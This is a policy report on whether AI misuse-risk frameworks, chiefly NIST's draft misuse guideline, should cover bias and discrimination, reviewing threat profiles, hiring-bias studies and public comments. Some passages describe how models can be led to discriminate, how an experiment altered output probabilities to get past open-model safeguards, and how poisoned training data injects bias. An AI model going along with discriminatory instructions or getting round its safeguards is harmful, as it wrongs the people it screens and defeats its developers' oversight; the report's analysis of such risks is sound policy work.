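# Whether misuse-risk frameworks for AI should cover bias and discrimination alongside weapons and cyber harms

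## What misuse-risk frameworks are, and four ways discrimination can bear on them

A misuse-risk framework sets out how developers of AI models should identify, measure, reduce and report the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. AI companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023, and government bodies have since written their own. Most cover foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks.

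These documents mostly cover weapons and serious crime. Almost all of them include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some add child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes sexual deepfakes of real people. Discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or disability appears much less often. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that only a minority of company frameworks go beyond CBRN, cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour to subjects such as unlawful discrimination at scale. Civil-rights groups, some legislators and some scholars want the frameworks to cover discrimination, but many drafters and governments have omitted it or left it to other rules.

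### What a developer does under a framework

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft guideline from NIST, the US government's standards institute, sets seven objectives: identify the risk of misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, and measure, mitigate, monitor and disclose the risk.

The work starts before training, when the developer estimates what the planned model will be able to do, usually from similar models already in use, and writes threat profiles. A threat profile has four parts: a malicious task, the actor who wants it done, how that actor could use the model to do it, and how harm would follow. One profile might describe a criminal gang that wants to extort money from a hospital, uses the model to find flaws in the hospital's software, and locks the patient records until someone pays.

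For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Only the marginal risk is attributed to the model, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If the gang would succeed one time in ten with ordinary hacking software and three times in twenty with the model's help, the model adds one success in every twenty attempts. NIST advises developers to look for such effects on the scale, frequency, cost and effectiveness of the malicious activity, and to allow for barriers that no model removes, such as the difficulty of obtaining dangerous materials.

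The developer then sets a limit on how much risk it will tolerate, which NIST leaves to each organisation to decide. Companies often write the limit as an if-then commitment. For example, if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices make a CBRN weapon, the developer adds stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. The tests include measurements of capability and attempts by a "red team" to get round the model's safeguards. Those safeguards may consist of filters on the training data, training to refuse harmful requests, or separate classifiers that detect and block them. If the remaining risk is too high, NIST advises the developer to consider changing or delaying the release. After release, the developer watches for misuse, takes reports from outsiders, and publishes accounts of its methods and of incidents.

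In practice, a harm is "in scope" when the framework supplies a threat profile for it and a limit that could hold up a release. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards. They had tests for that danger and a threshold to compare the results with. A harm outside the framework has no such profile or limit, though it may still fall under civil-rights law, a company's usage policy or some other guideline.

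### Misuse, bias and discrimination

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI by how the harm comes about. In misuse, someone intends to do harm. In a malfunction or accident, the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The EU AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" for a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models (the EU's name for foundation models), so a risk of deliberate misuse can also be a systemic risk in EU law.

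Discrimination does not fit neatly into any one of these categories, partly because people use "discrimination" and "bias" as if they meant the same thing. Model bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes social groups, whether or not anyone intends it. Discrimination is worse treatment of people, or worse outcomes for them, because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. A model can follow an instruction to discriminate even if it has no bias, and a biased model that is never used outside a laboratory may not lead to any discrimination.

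Some differences in treatment are lawful. US federal law generally prohibits discrimination based on protected attributes, but *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) lists exceptions, including job qualifications necessary to an employer's business. The law sometimes requires people to take a difference into account. US employers, for example, must make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. A test that flagged every difference in treatment between groups would therefore flag some lawful conduct.

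Lawyers also distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. An employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman discriminates directly, which is called disparate treatment in the United States. An employer who sets a minimum height for a desk job applies the same rule to everyone but excludes far more women than men. Without a good enough justification, this is indirect discrimination, or disparate impact. Neither kind of discrimination requires malice, which matters for misuse frameworks because misuse by definition involves someone who intends harm.

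The harms also differ in kind. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) makes the usual distinction between allocative harm, which is an unfair distribution of resources, opportunities and burdens, and representational harm, which comes from demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group. An unfairly refused loan is an allocative harm, while a chatbot's racial slur does representational harm. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define representational harm more precisely, using a distinction from the philosophy of language between what a speaker does in saying something, such as insulting someone, and the effect of saying it. On their account, the model's output is the act and the representational harm is the effect.

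*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics evaluations, counted 198 measures related to allocative harm and 104 related to representational harm, though many can be interpreted in more than one way. The best-known bias tests for language models, however, evaluate text. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) takes up an older argument that such tests don't measure allocative harm, because a model can answer questions about social groups evenhandedly and still treat their members differently when making decisions.

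### The four ways

Discrimination can bear on a misuse-risk framework in four ways, which disputes about scope often run together:

1. Deliberate discriminatory misuse: an employer tells a model to reject applicants of one race.
2. Unintended model bias: an employer tells a model to rank applicants on merit, and applicants of that race come out lower.
3. Unequal victims: a deepfake tool works on a photograph of anyone, and people use it mostly against women.
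4. Unequal safeguards: a filter meant to stop misuse blocks harmless text in a minority dialect.

Only deliberate discrimination is misuse in the ordinary sense, and it fits all four parts of a threat profile. An employer (the actor) might instruct a model (the method) to screen out applicants from a particular group (the task), who would then lose jobs (the harm). The marginal risk is hard to estimate. A prejudiced employer could always discard the applications by hand, so the model would add risk only by making the discrimination faster, more widespread, or seemingly neutral. Whether the harm is serious enough to include is a separate question. The NIST draft deals with misuse that threatens public safety or national security, so a framework can leave out a harm even when it is clearly deliberate.

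There is little evidence on how models respond to such employers. The closest experiment is *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), which asked 18 language models to pick 25 interview questions from a bank of 200. Fifty of the questions were unlawful under US federal employment law, most of them about disability, religion, or sex and marital status. When the models had only a job description, none chose more than 6.6% unlawful questions. *HireWatch* then added memos from inside or outside the company, including an internal policy with mandatory areas to assess and a memo passing on an insurer's demand that candidates have no pre-existing conditions. Under those two memos, the worst models chose unlawful questions more than 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random. Newer models mostly did far better. With the insurance memo, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose unlawful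 questions 41.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 0.6%. An unlawful question does not necessarily lead to a rejection, and a manager who asks about childcare may mean no harm. But the results suggest that models differ a good deal in whether they go along with a discriminatory employer, and that developers can test for this.

When a model's bias is unintended, the threat profile has no actor, so there is no malicious request to refuse and no account to close. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested for this kind of bias by giving 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, with a neutral instruction to decide who should get a call. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White-coded names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with the 1.6 points economists had found among human recruiters at large US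 firms. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Morla and colleagues tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found only small effects, all in hiring, where white male names received the lowest scores. They caution that names also signal social class. Given these mixed results, a developer cannot assume which group a model will disfavour, or that it will disfavour any.

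An unintended bias can become a means of deliberate misuse, as when a user discovers that a model ranks some group lower and picks the model for that reason.

In the case of unequal victims, there is a malicious actor, and the misuse may already be in scope under another name. Bengio and colleagues report that the vast majority of "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images from ordinary photographs, explicitly target women. A developer who knows who gets hurt can estimate the impact better and consult the people most at risk. This case can also overlap with deliberate discriminatory misuse. A blackmailer who picks women because he expects them to pay may have no wish to degrade women as a group, but someone who makes the images to drive women out of politics does.

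Unequal safeguards come from the developer's own efforts to prevent harm. CDT, a US civil-liberties organisation, and Data & Society, a research institute, commented jointly on NIST's first draft in 2024. They cite research in which automated data filters disproportionately removed images of LGBTQ+ people, and warn that detectors for sexual deepfakes could likewise work badly on images of the same people. A safeguard can thus fail a group by blocking its harmless material or by missing the abuse aimed at it. Both failures concern how well the developer manages misuse, rather than misuse itself, and a developer could check a filter's error rates for each group even under a framework that doesn't list discrimination as a harm.

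### The arguments over scope

CDT and Data & Society argue that leaving bias out would signal to developers that they should care less about misuse that mainly harms marginalised groups. They also argue that developers who ignore bias will choose poor remedies for the other harms, because prejudice partly determines who suffers from them. They think discriminatory misuse is likely to be at least as common as the kinds of misuse NIST prioritised.

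On the other side, Bengio and colleagues covered bias in their 2025 edition but narrowed the 2026 one to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Their reasons were that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that other bodies already assess the broader concerns. Drafters can add that threat profiles and safeguards against malicious users do not suit a harm that has no malicious user. A third objection is that a limit on release needs a test that developers can run, and the 12 practitioners interviewed for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) were often unable to use the public tools for measuring such harms. The last objection concerns marginal risk, since employers and landlords discriminated long before foundation models existed and do not need one to do it.

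## The US misuse guidelines of 2024 and 2025 and the objections to leaving out bias

The US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, released two drafts of its misuse guideline, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and January 2025. Neither covers bias. Between the two drafts, civil-liberties groups, researchers and a trade association commented on the guideline, and some of them argued that its scope was wrong.

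### What each draft covers

In the 2024 draft, NIST named bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) as "important risks" that the guideline did not address. NIST wrote that developers and others should manage these risks as well, and referred them to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and that framework's supplement on generative AI.

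The 2025 draft no longer names the three risks. NIST wrote instead that the guideline "does not address all important risks from foundation models", and pointed to the same three documents. Someone who read only this version would not learn from its scope section that the guideline leaves out bias.

NIST narrowed the guideline in other ways too. The 2024 draft already asked developers to compare a model with the tools that malicious actors have anyway, but the 2025 draft limits the whole document to marginal risk. It also adds appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on any other harm. As examples of threats to profile, NIST suggested CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, CSAM and NCII in 2024, but only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks in 2025.

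Both drafts exclude accidental harms in a note. This exclusion covers unintended model bias, so such bias stayed outside the guideline even after NIST stopped naming it. The 2024 draft explicitly excluded discrimination, whether or not it was deliberate. Under the 2025 wording, a developer could treat deliberate discrimination as misuse if it threatened "public safety", which NIST defines as security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of them. The later draft is therefore broader in this one respect, though NIST probably did not intend it to be.

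NIST also never limited its guidelines to catastrophic harms. Both drafts cover child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery as present-day harms, though a fake nude photograph of one woman can hurt her badly without endangering a country. NIST did not explain why such images are a matter of public safety and a campaign to keep an ethnic group out of housing is not. *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (Titus and Langevin, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, described the guideline as a step towards mitigating "catastrophic risks", a description that fits engineered epidemics better than image abuse.

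The guideline also covers less image abuse than it seems to. It applies to foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). NIST conceded in 2024 that people can also misuse smaller, specialised models, including some image generators. The guideline doesn't cover sexual deepfakes made with those generators.

Two passages in the 2025 draft are in tension with the exclusions. The glossary describes red-teaming as a search for flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", yet under the practices, the red team tests whether malicious actors can get past the safeguards. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST also invites organisations to consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise, so it was willing to consider accidents where it thought the stakes were high enough.

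### The objections of CDT and Data & Society

In September 2024, CDT and Data & Society told NIST that leaving out misuse of this kind would be a "significant failure". They argued, in part, that a malicious user could exploit a model's existing biases, retrain it or get round its safeguards to spread stereotypes, confirm prejudices or distribute resources unfairly.

The two groups' main example comes from an experiment on open models, which people can download and run themselves. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing among the likelier ones. Researchers altered those probabilities to get round the safeguards, and could then get an answer to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minority groups. The experiment is good evidence that the safeguards on open models are weak, but the same method would presumably work on a request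 about explosives. It is poor evidence of marginal risk, since a hateful programmer can write such a game unaided. The two groups also mention Russia's use of social media to widen social divisions before the 2016 US election. That example shows that the motive exists, but also that people could act on it without foundation models.

Even so, this objection is the hardest for NIST to answer. A person who uses a model to shut out an ethnic group is deliberately causing harm, which is what NIST means by misuse. In 2024 NIST put discrimination in the same sentence as hallucination, as though all discrimination were unintentional.

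CDT and Data & Society gave no figures for their claim that discriminatory misuse is likely to be at least as common as the listed kinds. Such figures would not settle the matter anyway, because NIST also considers the size of a harm and offers no way to compare a common, moderate harm, such as wrongful refusals of a flat, with a rare, enormous one, such as an epidemic.

The two groups also pointed out that the harms on NIST's list fall unequally. NCII mostly affects women and LGBTQ+ people, for instance, and different kinds of phishing deceive people of different ages. They concluded that developers who ignore bias will choose poor remedies. That claim is too strong, because a filter that reliably blocked fake nudes of anybody would protect women most, whether or not its designers had thought about sexism. Knowing who the victims are does help in harder cases. A developer worried about phishing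 might check whether a model will write scams aimed at pensioners as well as scams aimed at office workers. But the developer can do this within a threat profile for phishing, so the point supports better profiles of the listed harms rather than a longer list.

The same is true of their warning about unequal safeguards. Both NIST drafts caution that safeguards can have drawbacks in areas such as transparency, research and user privacy. They don't list unequal error rates between groups, which NIST could have added in half a sentence.

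Their remaining objection is that leaving out bias signals that it is a lower priority. CDT and Data & Society offered no evidence that developers read guidelines this way, and in 2024 NIST did tell developers to manage bias under other guidance. However, an industry comment gives the objection some support. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, warned NIST that policymakers had begun to write its guidance into law, as Colorado had done. A harm left out of voluntary guidance may therefore also be left out of laws based on it.

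### A threat profile for discrimination

The simplest way to see whether discrimination fits NIST's method is to apply the method to it. NIST asks the developer to complete the four parts of a threat profile, break the malicious activity into a chain of tasks, judge how much the model helps with each, and estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm.

Suppose a letting agency uses a model to answer enquiries about its several thousand flats, and one of its agents wants to keep out people of a particular national origin. The agent has to guess where each enquirer comes from, turn the unwanted ones away without making them suspicious, and keep records that would satisfy an inspector. A list of surnames would work almost as well as a model for guessing origin. The model is more useful for turning people away, because it can send each of them a polite, differently worded excuse. It can also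 invent a neutral reason for every refusal to put in the records.

Now suppose that the agent has no such wish and simply asks the model to offer viewings to the most promising enquirers, but that people of the same origin get fewer viewings all the same. The entries for the two agents look like this:

| Field | Prejudiced agent | Well-meaning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious task | Turn away people of one national origin without their noticing | Empty |
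| Threat actor | The agent, or a landlord who gives the agent orders | Empty |
| Way of using the model | Guess origins, write excuses, invent neutral reasons | Ordinary use: rank enquiries and reply |
| How harm follows | People lose the chance of a home and cannot tell why | The same |
| Likelihood | Depends on how many agents would try it, which nobody knows | Measurable with matched enquiries |
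| Marginal risk | The speed and plausibility that the model adds to refusals by hand | The model's gap between groups, compared with that of human agents |

Every field can be filled in for the prejudiced agent, and the later steps of the guideline work too. The developer can test the model on invented enquiries without harming anyone, whereas NIST notes that realistic tests for some other kinds of misuse would be too dangerous or unethical to run. A red team can try disguised instructions, such as a request to favour people who would "fit in" with the neighbours. The developer can train the model to refuse and close the accounts of agencies that keep trying.

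The guidelines' format could therefore accommodate deliberate discrimination, but their restriction to public safety risks is an obstacle. One agent's instruction to discriminate hardly threatens economic security, though the same instruction would come closer to doing so if someone built it into software that most agencies used.

NIST's advice on stopping malicious users does not apply to the well-meaning agent, but its advice on measurement suits unintended bias quite well, because likelihood and marginal risk are easier to estimate in this case. The developer can send the model enquiries that differ only in the name, like the job applications in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, count the viewings it offers in reply, and compare the result with what human agents do.

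Real agencies may fall between these two. If an agency notices the gap and carries on because it is convenient, the bias becomes deliberate misuse, but the developer would still see nothing suspicious in the agency's requests.

### Bias as a security weakness

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, argued in its *Comments to NIST on Managing the Risks of Misuse* (2024) that bias risks are misuse risks because bias makes models easier to attack. According to EPIC, attackers can use "implicit biases" to reconstruct a model's parameters and the data behind it. They can also inject biases into a model to change its output, for instance to distort financial decisions and unsettle markets. EPIC added that bias can cause false positives and false negatives in a developer's tests, leading the developer to misjudge the dangers. It concluded that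 a misuse framework with no methods for managing bias and discrimination would be of limited use.

EPIC based its claims about attackers mainly on a NIST report that classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. NIST has since revised the report, and introduced the 2025 edition as guidance on attacks that make AI systems malfunction. The keywords in the draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), include evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse, but not bias or discrimination. Keywords are only a rough guide to a report's contents, but these are enough to sort EPIC's examples.

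Reconstructing the training data is a privacy breach, and "implicit bias" has a technical meaning in this context. Many different settings of a neural network may fit the training data equally well, and the training method tends to settle on some of them rather than others, which researchers call its implicit bias. Someone who knows this tendency can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the finished network. EPIC seems to have used the phrase in this sense, since a prejudice against some group would not by itself reveal a network's parameters. Bias in this sense has nothing to do with race or sex, so a developer could remove all discrimination from a model and leave it just as exposed to the attack.

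Injecting bias mostly means poisoning training data. An attacker might add thousands of invented loan defaults from one town to a lender's training data, and the model would then refuse good borrowers who live there. EPIC's example of unsettled financial markets involves no protected group, but an attacker could pick the town because of who lives in it. That would be deliberate discriminatory misuse, and a threat profile for it would include an actor, a task and a method.

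Errors in testing are measurement problems that can affect everyone alike, as when a test is too easy. They count as unequal safeguards only when they are worse for some groups, for example if a detector misses threats in a minority language.

EPIC used "bias" variously to mean a statistical tendency, tampering with data, and unfair treatment of people. Its argument supports its narrower request that NIST list bias injection among the known misuse risks, but it does not show that a developer must address discrimination to keep a model secure.

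More broadly, EPIC urged NIST to treat misuse as an extension of the older risks of automated decisions, not as a different kind of risk that needs its own practices. The letting agency example partly supports this, because the same matched enquiries can reveal either the effect of a prejudiced agent's instruction or an unintended gap. But a prejudiced agent will rephrase a refused request, whereas nobody behind an unintended gap is trying to get around the safeguards. Much of NIST's advice on red teams, account monitoring and margins of safety exists because malicious users adapt.

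### The case for a narrower focus

More than 70 experts sent NIST feedback on the 2024 draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Several commenters wanted the guidelines to set clearer priorities. Their reasons concerned biology, computing power and measurement rather than bias, so applying them to discrimination requires a further inference.

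The clearest argument for ranking harms by severity is in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The centre argued that developers cannot test a model for every possible biological accident or crime, so they should focus first on risks that could start a pandemic, such as help with recreating an extinct virus or designing a new one. Once such an outbreak began, there might be little chance of stopping its global spread.

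Wrongly refusing someone a flat is serious, but the harm does not spread, and a court can sometimes award compensation. On this reasoning, discrimination would be a much lower priority, but it would still be included, since the centre presented pandemic risks as the minimum for governance and said that other biological harms need governing too. The shortage of capacity is also partly a shortage of specialists, and a fair-housing expert can test how a model treats tenants without taking up a virologist's time, although the developer has to pay them both.

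The severity argument also weakens the rule that only deliberate harm counts. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted biosecurity assessments to look for grave risks "regardless of human intent", and it asked NIST either to cover accidental misuse or to write a separate document about it. It added that the executive order behind the guideline had not confined NIST to deliberate misuse. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, acknowledged the focus on malicious actors in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but noted a need for future guidance on accidents and misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend. If severity is the test, unintended bias ranks low because the harm is smaller, not because it is unintended. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) would also rank low on that test, yet NIST included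 it.

Some commenters wanted to narrow the range of models covered. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (2024) that the fullest set of practices should apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that developers of less capable models could follow a lighter version. This makes sense for dangers that grow with a model's abilities. Discrimination doesn't obviously do so, since a model far below the threshold can already sort enquiries by surname. A framework that concentrates on the most powerful models would therefore miss many models that could be used to discriminate, which is a reason to deal with discrimination somewhere else.

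SIIA was more concerned about measurement. It said the methods for understanding and reducing misuse risk were in their infancy, and asked NIST to label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance for it exists. It also objected that NIST had concentrated on developers, although the risk depends heavily on who uses a model and how. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) similarly asks NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context. Discrimination in letting depends heavily on context, such as which flats were vacant and who eventually moved in, which the agency knows and the developer does not. This is a good argument for putting duties on the agency, but a weaker one for sparing the developer, because only the developer can train the model to refuse a plainly discriminatory instruction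 before any agency uses it.

Commenters also disagreed about marginal risk, which SIIA favoured as the measure. Titus and Langevin wanted NIST to mention absolute risk as well, meaning all the misuse risk that a model poses in a given setting. The choice makes a large difference for harms that existed before AI. Suppose a city's letting agents would wrongly turn away 1,000 people a year without AI, and 1,050 once they all use a model to screen applicants. The absolute figure is 1,050 and the marginal figure is 50. NIST chose the marginal figure in 2025. That is fair to the developer, who did not cause the other 1,000 refusals, but it makes discrimination look like a small problem even when agents use the model for every refusal.

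Titus and Langevin thought that NIST had paid too little attention to social factors, and wanted it to give more weight to people with direct experience of the harms. On this they were close to CDT and Data & Society, and they did not ask for a narrower guideline overall. SIIA and the Johns Hopkins centre did not object to covering bias either, though their arguments can help to justify excluding it.

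### CDT's second comment and the state of the guideline

CDT commented again in March 2025, this time without Data & Society, and its position had softened. It now accepted that one document could not realistically deal with all the risks, and it thanked NIST for being more explicit about the guideline's limited scope, although NIST had just deleted the words "bias" and "discrimination" from the scope section. CDT itself pointed out that the guideline does not help developers prevent improper biases in their models or the facilitation of unlawful discrimination.

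CDT thereby dropped its demand that NIST include bias in the guideline, but it still urged developers to keep reducing bias and the other excluded risks, using NIST's other guidance. It also pointed out that much of the advice is useful beyond public safety, since developers can anticipate any kind of harm, plan and test for it, and monitor for it after release. The matched enquiries in the letting example support this, because they do not require a malicious user.

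CDT's main request was now that developers consult independent experts when they write threat profiles, design tests and assemble red teams, because employees have an interest in the outcome. It also wanted NIST to make clear that these experts can be social scientists, who are better placed than engineers to find out how attackers behave or how people make and share NCII.

Such experts could address much of the 2024 criticism by telling a developer who the likely victims of a listed harm are and noticing when a filter fails one group more than another. They would do less about deliberate discriminatory misuse, unless they persuaded the developer to write a profile that NIST had not suggested. The objection about such misuse had been the strongest in 2024, and CDT did not press it again. The compromise also relies on NIST's other guidance continuing to address bias.

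NIST appears never to have finished the guideline. The latest text is still the voluntary draft of January 2025, on which comments closed on 15 March of that year. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, a company blog post updated in March 2026, describes the guideline as still active in August 2025. There is no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal by December 2026. NIST's centre for advanced AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has since published on other subjects, such as AI agents that do things nobody told them to do (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026).

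## What US federal guidance now says about bias

In both drafts of its misuse guideline, NIST referred readers to three other documents for the risks it had left out: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI Risk Management Framework, and that framework's supplement on generative AI, the Generative AI Profile. If those documents cover bias well, leaving it out of the misuse guideline does little harm. The Profile is the best place to start because it covers both weapons and bias.

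### One list for weapons and bias

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* came out in July 2024, the same month as the first misuse draft. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use generative AI. Its list of 12 risks includes both CBRN information and "harmful bias or homogenization", which covers amplifying old prejudices, performing unevenly across groups or languages, and producing outputs that are too similar. NIST suggests just over 200 actions and tags each with the risks it addresses.

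If the number of tags were the measure, bias would come out ahead. NIST tagged 57 actions with bias and 31 with CBRN, including 14 that carry both tags. But the actions are of different kinds:

| Stage | CBRN | Harmful bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Model the threats, and write a test plan before developing highly capable models | Work out the expected uses and their social effects with outside experts |
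| Measurement | Test regularly whether users can get round the safeguards | Run bias benchmarks, compare results across groups, look for sources of bias in the training data |
| Decision to release | Set minimum thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" | No specific action |
| Stopping | Have a plan to halt development or deployment | No specific action |
| After release | Monitor for CBRN risks | Monitor whether outputs are equitable across groups |

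NIST asks developers to measure bias in some detail but doesn't tie release decisions to the results. It does suggest comparing a model's outputs with the organisation's own risk tolerance, for both bias and CBRN, so a strict developer could still hold a model back. For CBRN, NIST asks for a test plan but says almost nothing about how to test, whereas its second misuse draft had about 16 pages on chemical and biological misuse alone. The shared list covers neither risk as fully as a misuse-risk framework covers weapons.

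Hateful content is a separate entry on the list, and NIST did apply that tag to the release thresholds. A model could therefore fail the "go/no-go" test for readily writing incitement against an ethnic group, but it would not fail for ranking that group's job applications lower.

The usual measures of bias can conflict, which is one obstacle to setting a threshold. NIST suggests several, including demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates for each group, and equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A model that approves exactly those 100 people makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points. A model that approves 50 men and 50 women satisfies parity, but it refuses at least ten men who would have repaid and accepts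 at least ten women who will not. A developer has to choose between the measures before it can set a limit, and NIST recommends only that organisations apply them "where appropriate".

The developer also needs a baseline to compare the model with, and NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people disagree about the right one when the harm is a gap between groups. It therefore limits its examples to cases where someone ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI system. This standard is close to marginal risk and has the same drawback. If a hiring model disfavours Black applicants less than the human recruiters it replaces, the harm is not clear-cut by this standard, even though the model still discriminates.

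NIST restricted the Profile to risks with some empirical evidence, and in July 2024 the evidence was stronger for bias than for biological weapons. Image models asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities. On biological weapons, NIST cited research in which language models gave attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. Yet NIST tied only CBRN risks to a plan for halting a system, presumably because an attack would do much more harm than bias. Developers' own tests in 2025 have since made that caution look justified.

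NIST offers one possible grouping of the 12 risks, which puts bias with technical failures and CBRN with misuse. Only one action does not fit this grouping. NIST suggests that organisations adopt acceptable-use policies against illegal uses, and tags this action with both CBRN and "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the 12 risks. The second tag looks like a leftover from an earlier version, but this action is the only place where the Profile treats unlawful discrimination as something a user might do on purpose. An acceptable-use policy is a sensible way to forbid such discrimination.

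### What became of the guidance after January 2025

NIST wrote the Profile and both misuse drafts under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, as he told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires officials to review all agency actions taken under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflict with the new policy. The new order also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The review applied equally to the Profile and the misuse guideline, including its guidance on weapons.

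The Biden White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 as a non-binding white paper, with protection from algorithmic discrimination as one of its five principles. Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not affect it, but the new administration removed it from the White House website, and it survives in the National Archives' copy of the Biden site. NIST's reference to the Blueprint therefore directs developers to the views of a former administration.

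In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to produce the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) and listed fairness and bias among the properties it must define. NIST accordingly included "fair with harmful bias managed" among the framework's characteristics of a trustworthy system.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the framework. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework does mention DEI, in a heading about the make-up of the workforce that manages AI risk. If NIST took the instruction literally, it would delete that heading and leave the passages on harmful bias alone. NIST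 may read the instruction more broadly, and the Profile could also be affected, since its list of risks includes misinformation and environmental impacts.

More than a year later, in August 2026, the revision was still unfinished, and NIST's website had a notice that a new version was in progress above the old text on harmful bias. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the Generative AI Profile in June, and NIST had also begun a profile for critical infrastructure. Anyone who follows the misuse drafts' references to these two documents will therefore still find advice on bias, though it is unclear how long it will remain.

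In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which had drafted the misuse guideline, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). (It has since changed its name again.) In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement does not mention bias. The institute had already left bias out of its misuse drafts, so this mostly confirmed the existing scope. The British government had made a similar change to its own institute a few months earlier. The Action Plan then gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for weapons and cyber risks, in partnership with their developers.

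### How the government now uses the word "bias"

Federal policy still addresses bias, but officials now mostly use the word to mean political slant. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order about the language models that agencies buy. Its "Unbiased AI Principles" require models to be truthful, to prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, and to be ideologically neutral. According to GovExec (2025), a news site for federal employees, the White House budget office sent agencies a memo in December telling them to review their existing contracts and amend those that did not meet the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies.

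The principles apply only to federal purchases, but a company that sells to the government may not want to maintain a separate version of its model for other customers. The principles can also conflict with NIST's advice. In the Profile, NIST suggests correcting "representational biases" with techniques such as re-ranking a model's outputs, but it does not say what level of representation to aim for. Suppose 10% of a country's chief executives are women, and an image model asked for chief executives draws women 3% of the time. Raising that share to 10% would make the model both fairer and more accurate. Someone who reads NIST's advice as a call for equal representation might raise it to 50%, which a federal buyer could call a distortion.

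Drafters who leave bias to "other rules" often have civil-rights law in mind, but enforcement of that law has shifted as well. In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, or indirect discrimination. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for the programmes it funds. A rejected applicant can still sue an employer, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. But applicants seldom know how a model scored other people, which an agency with the power to demand records could have found out.

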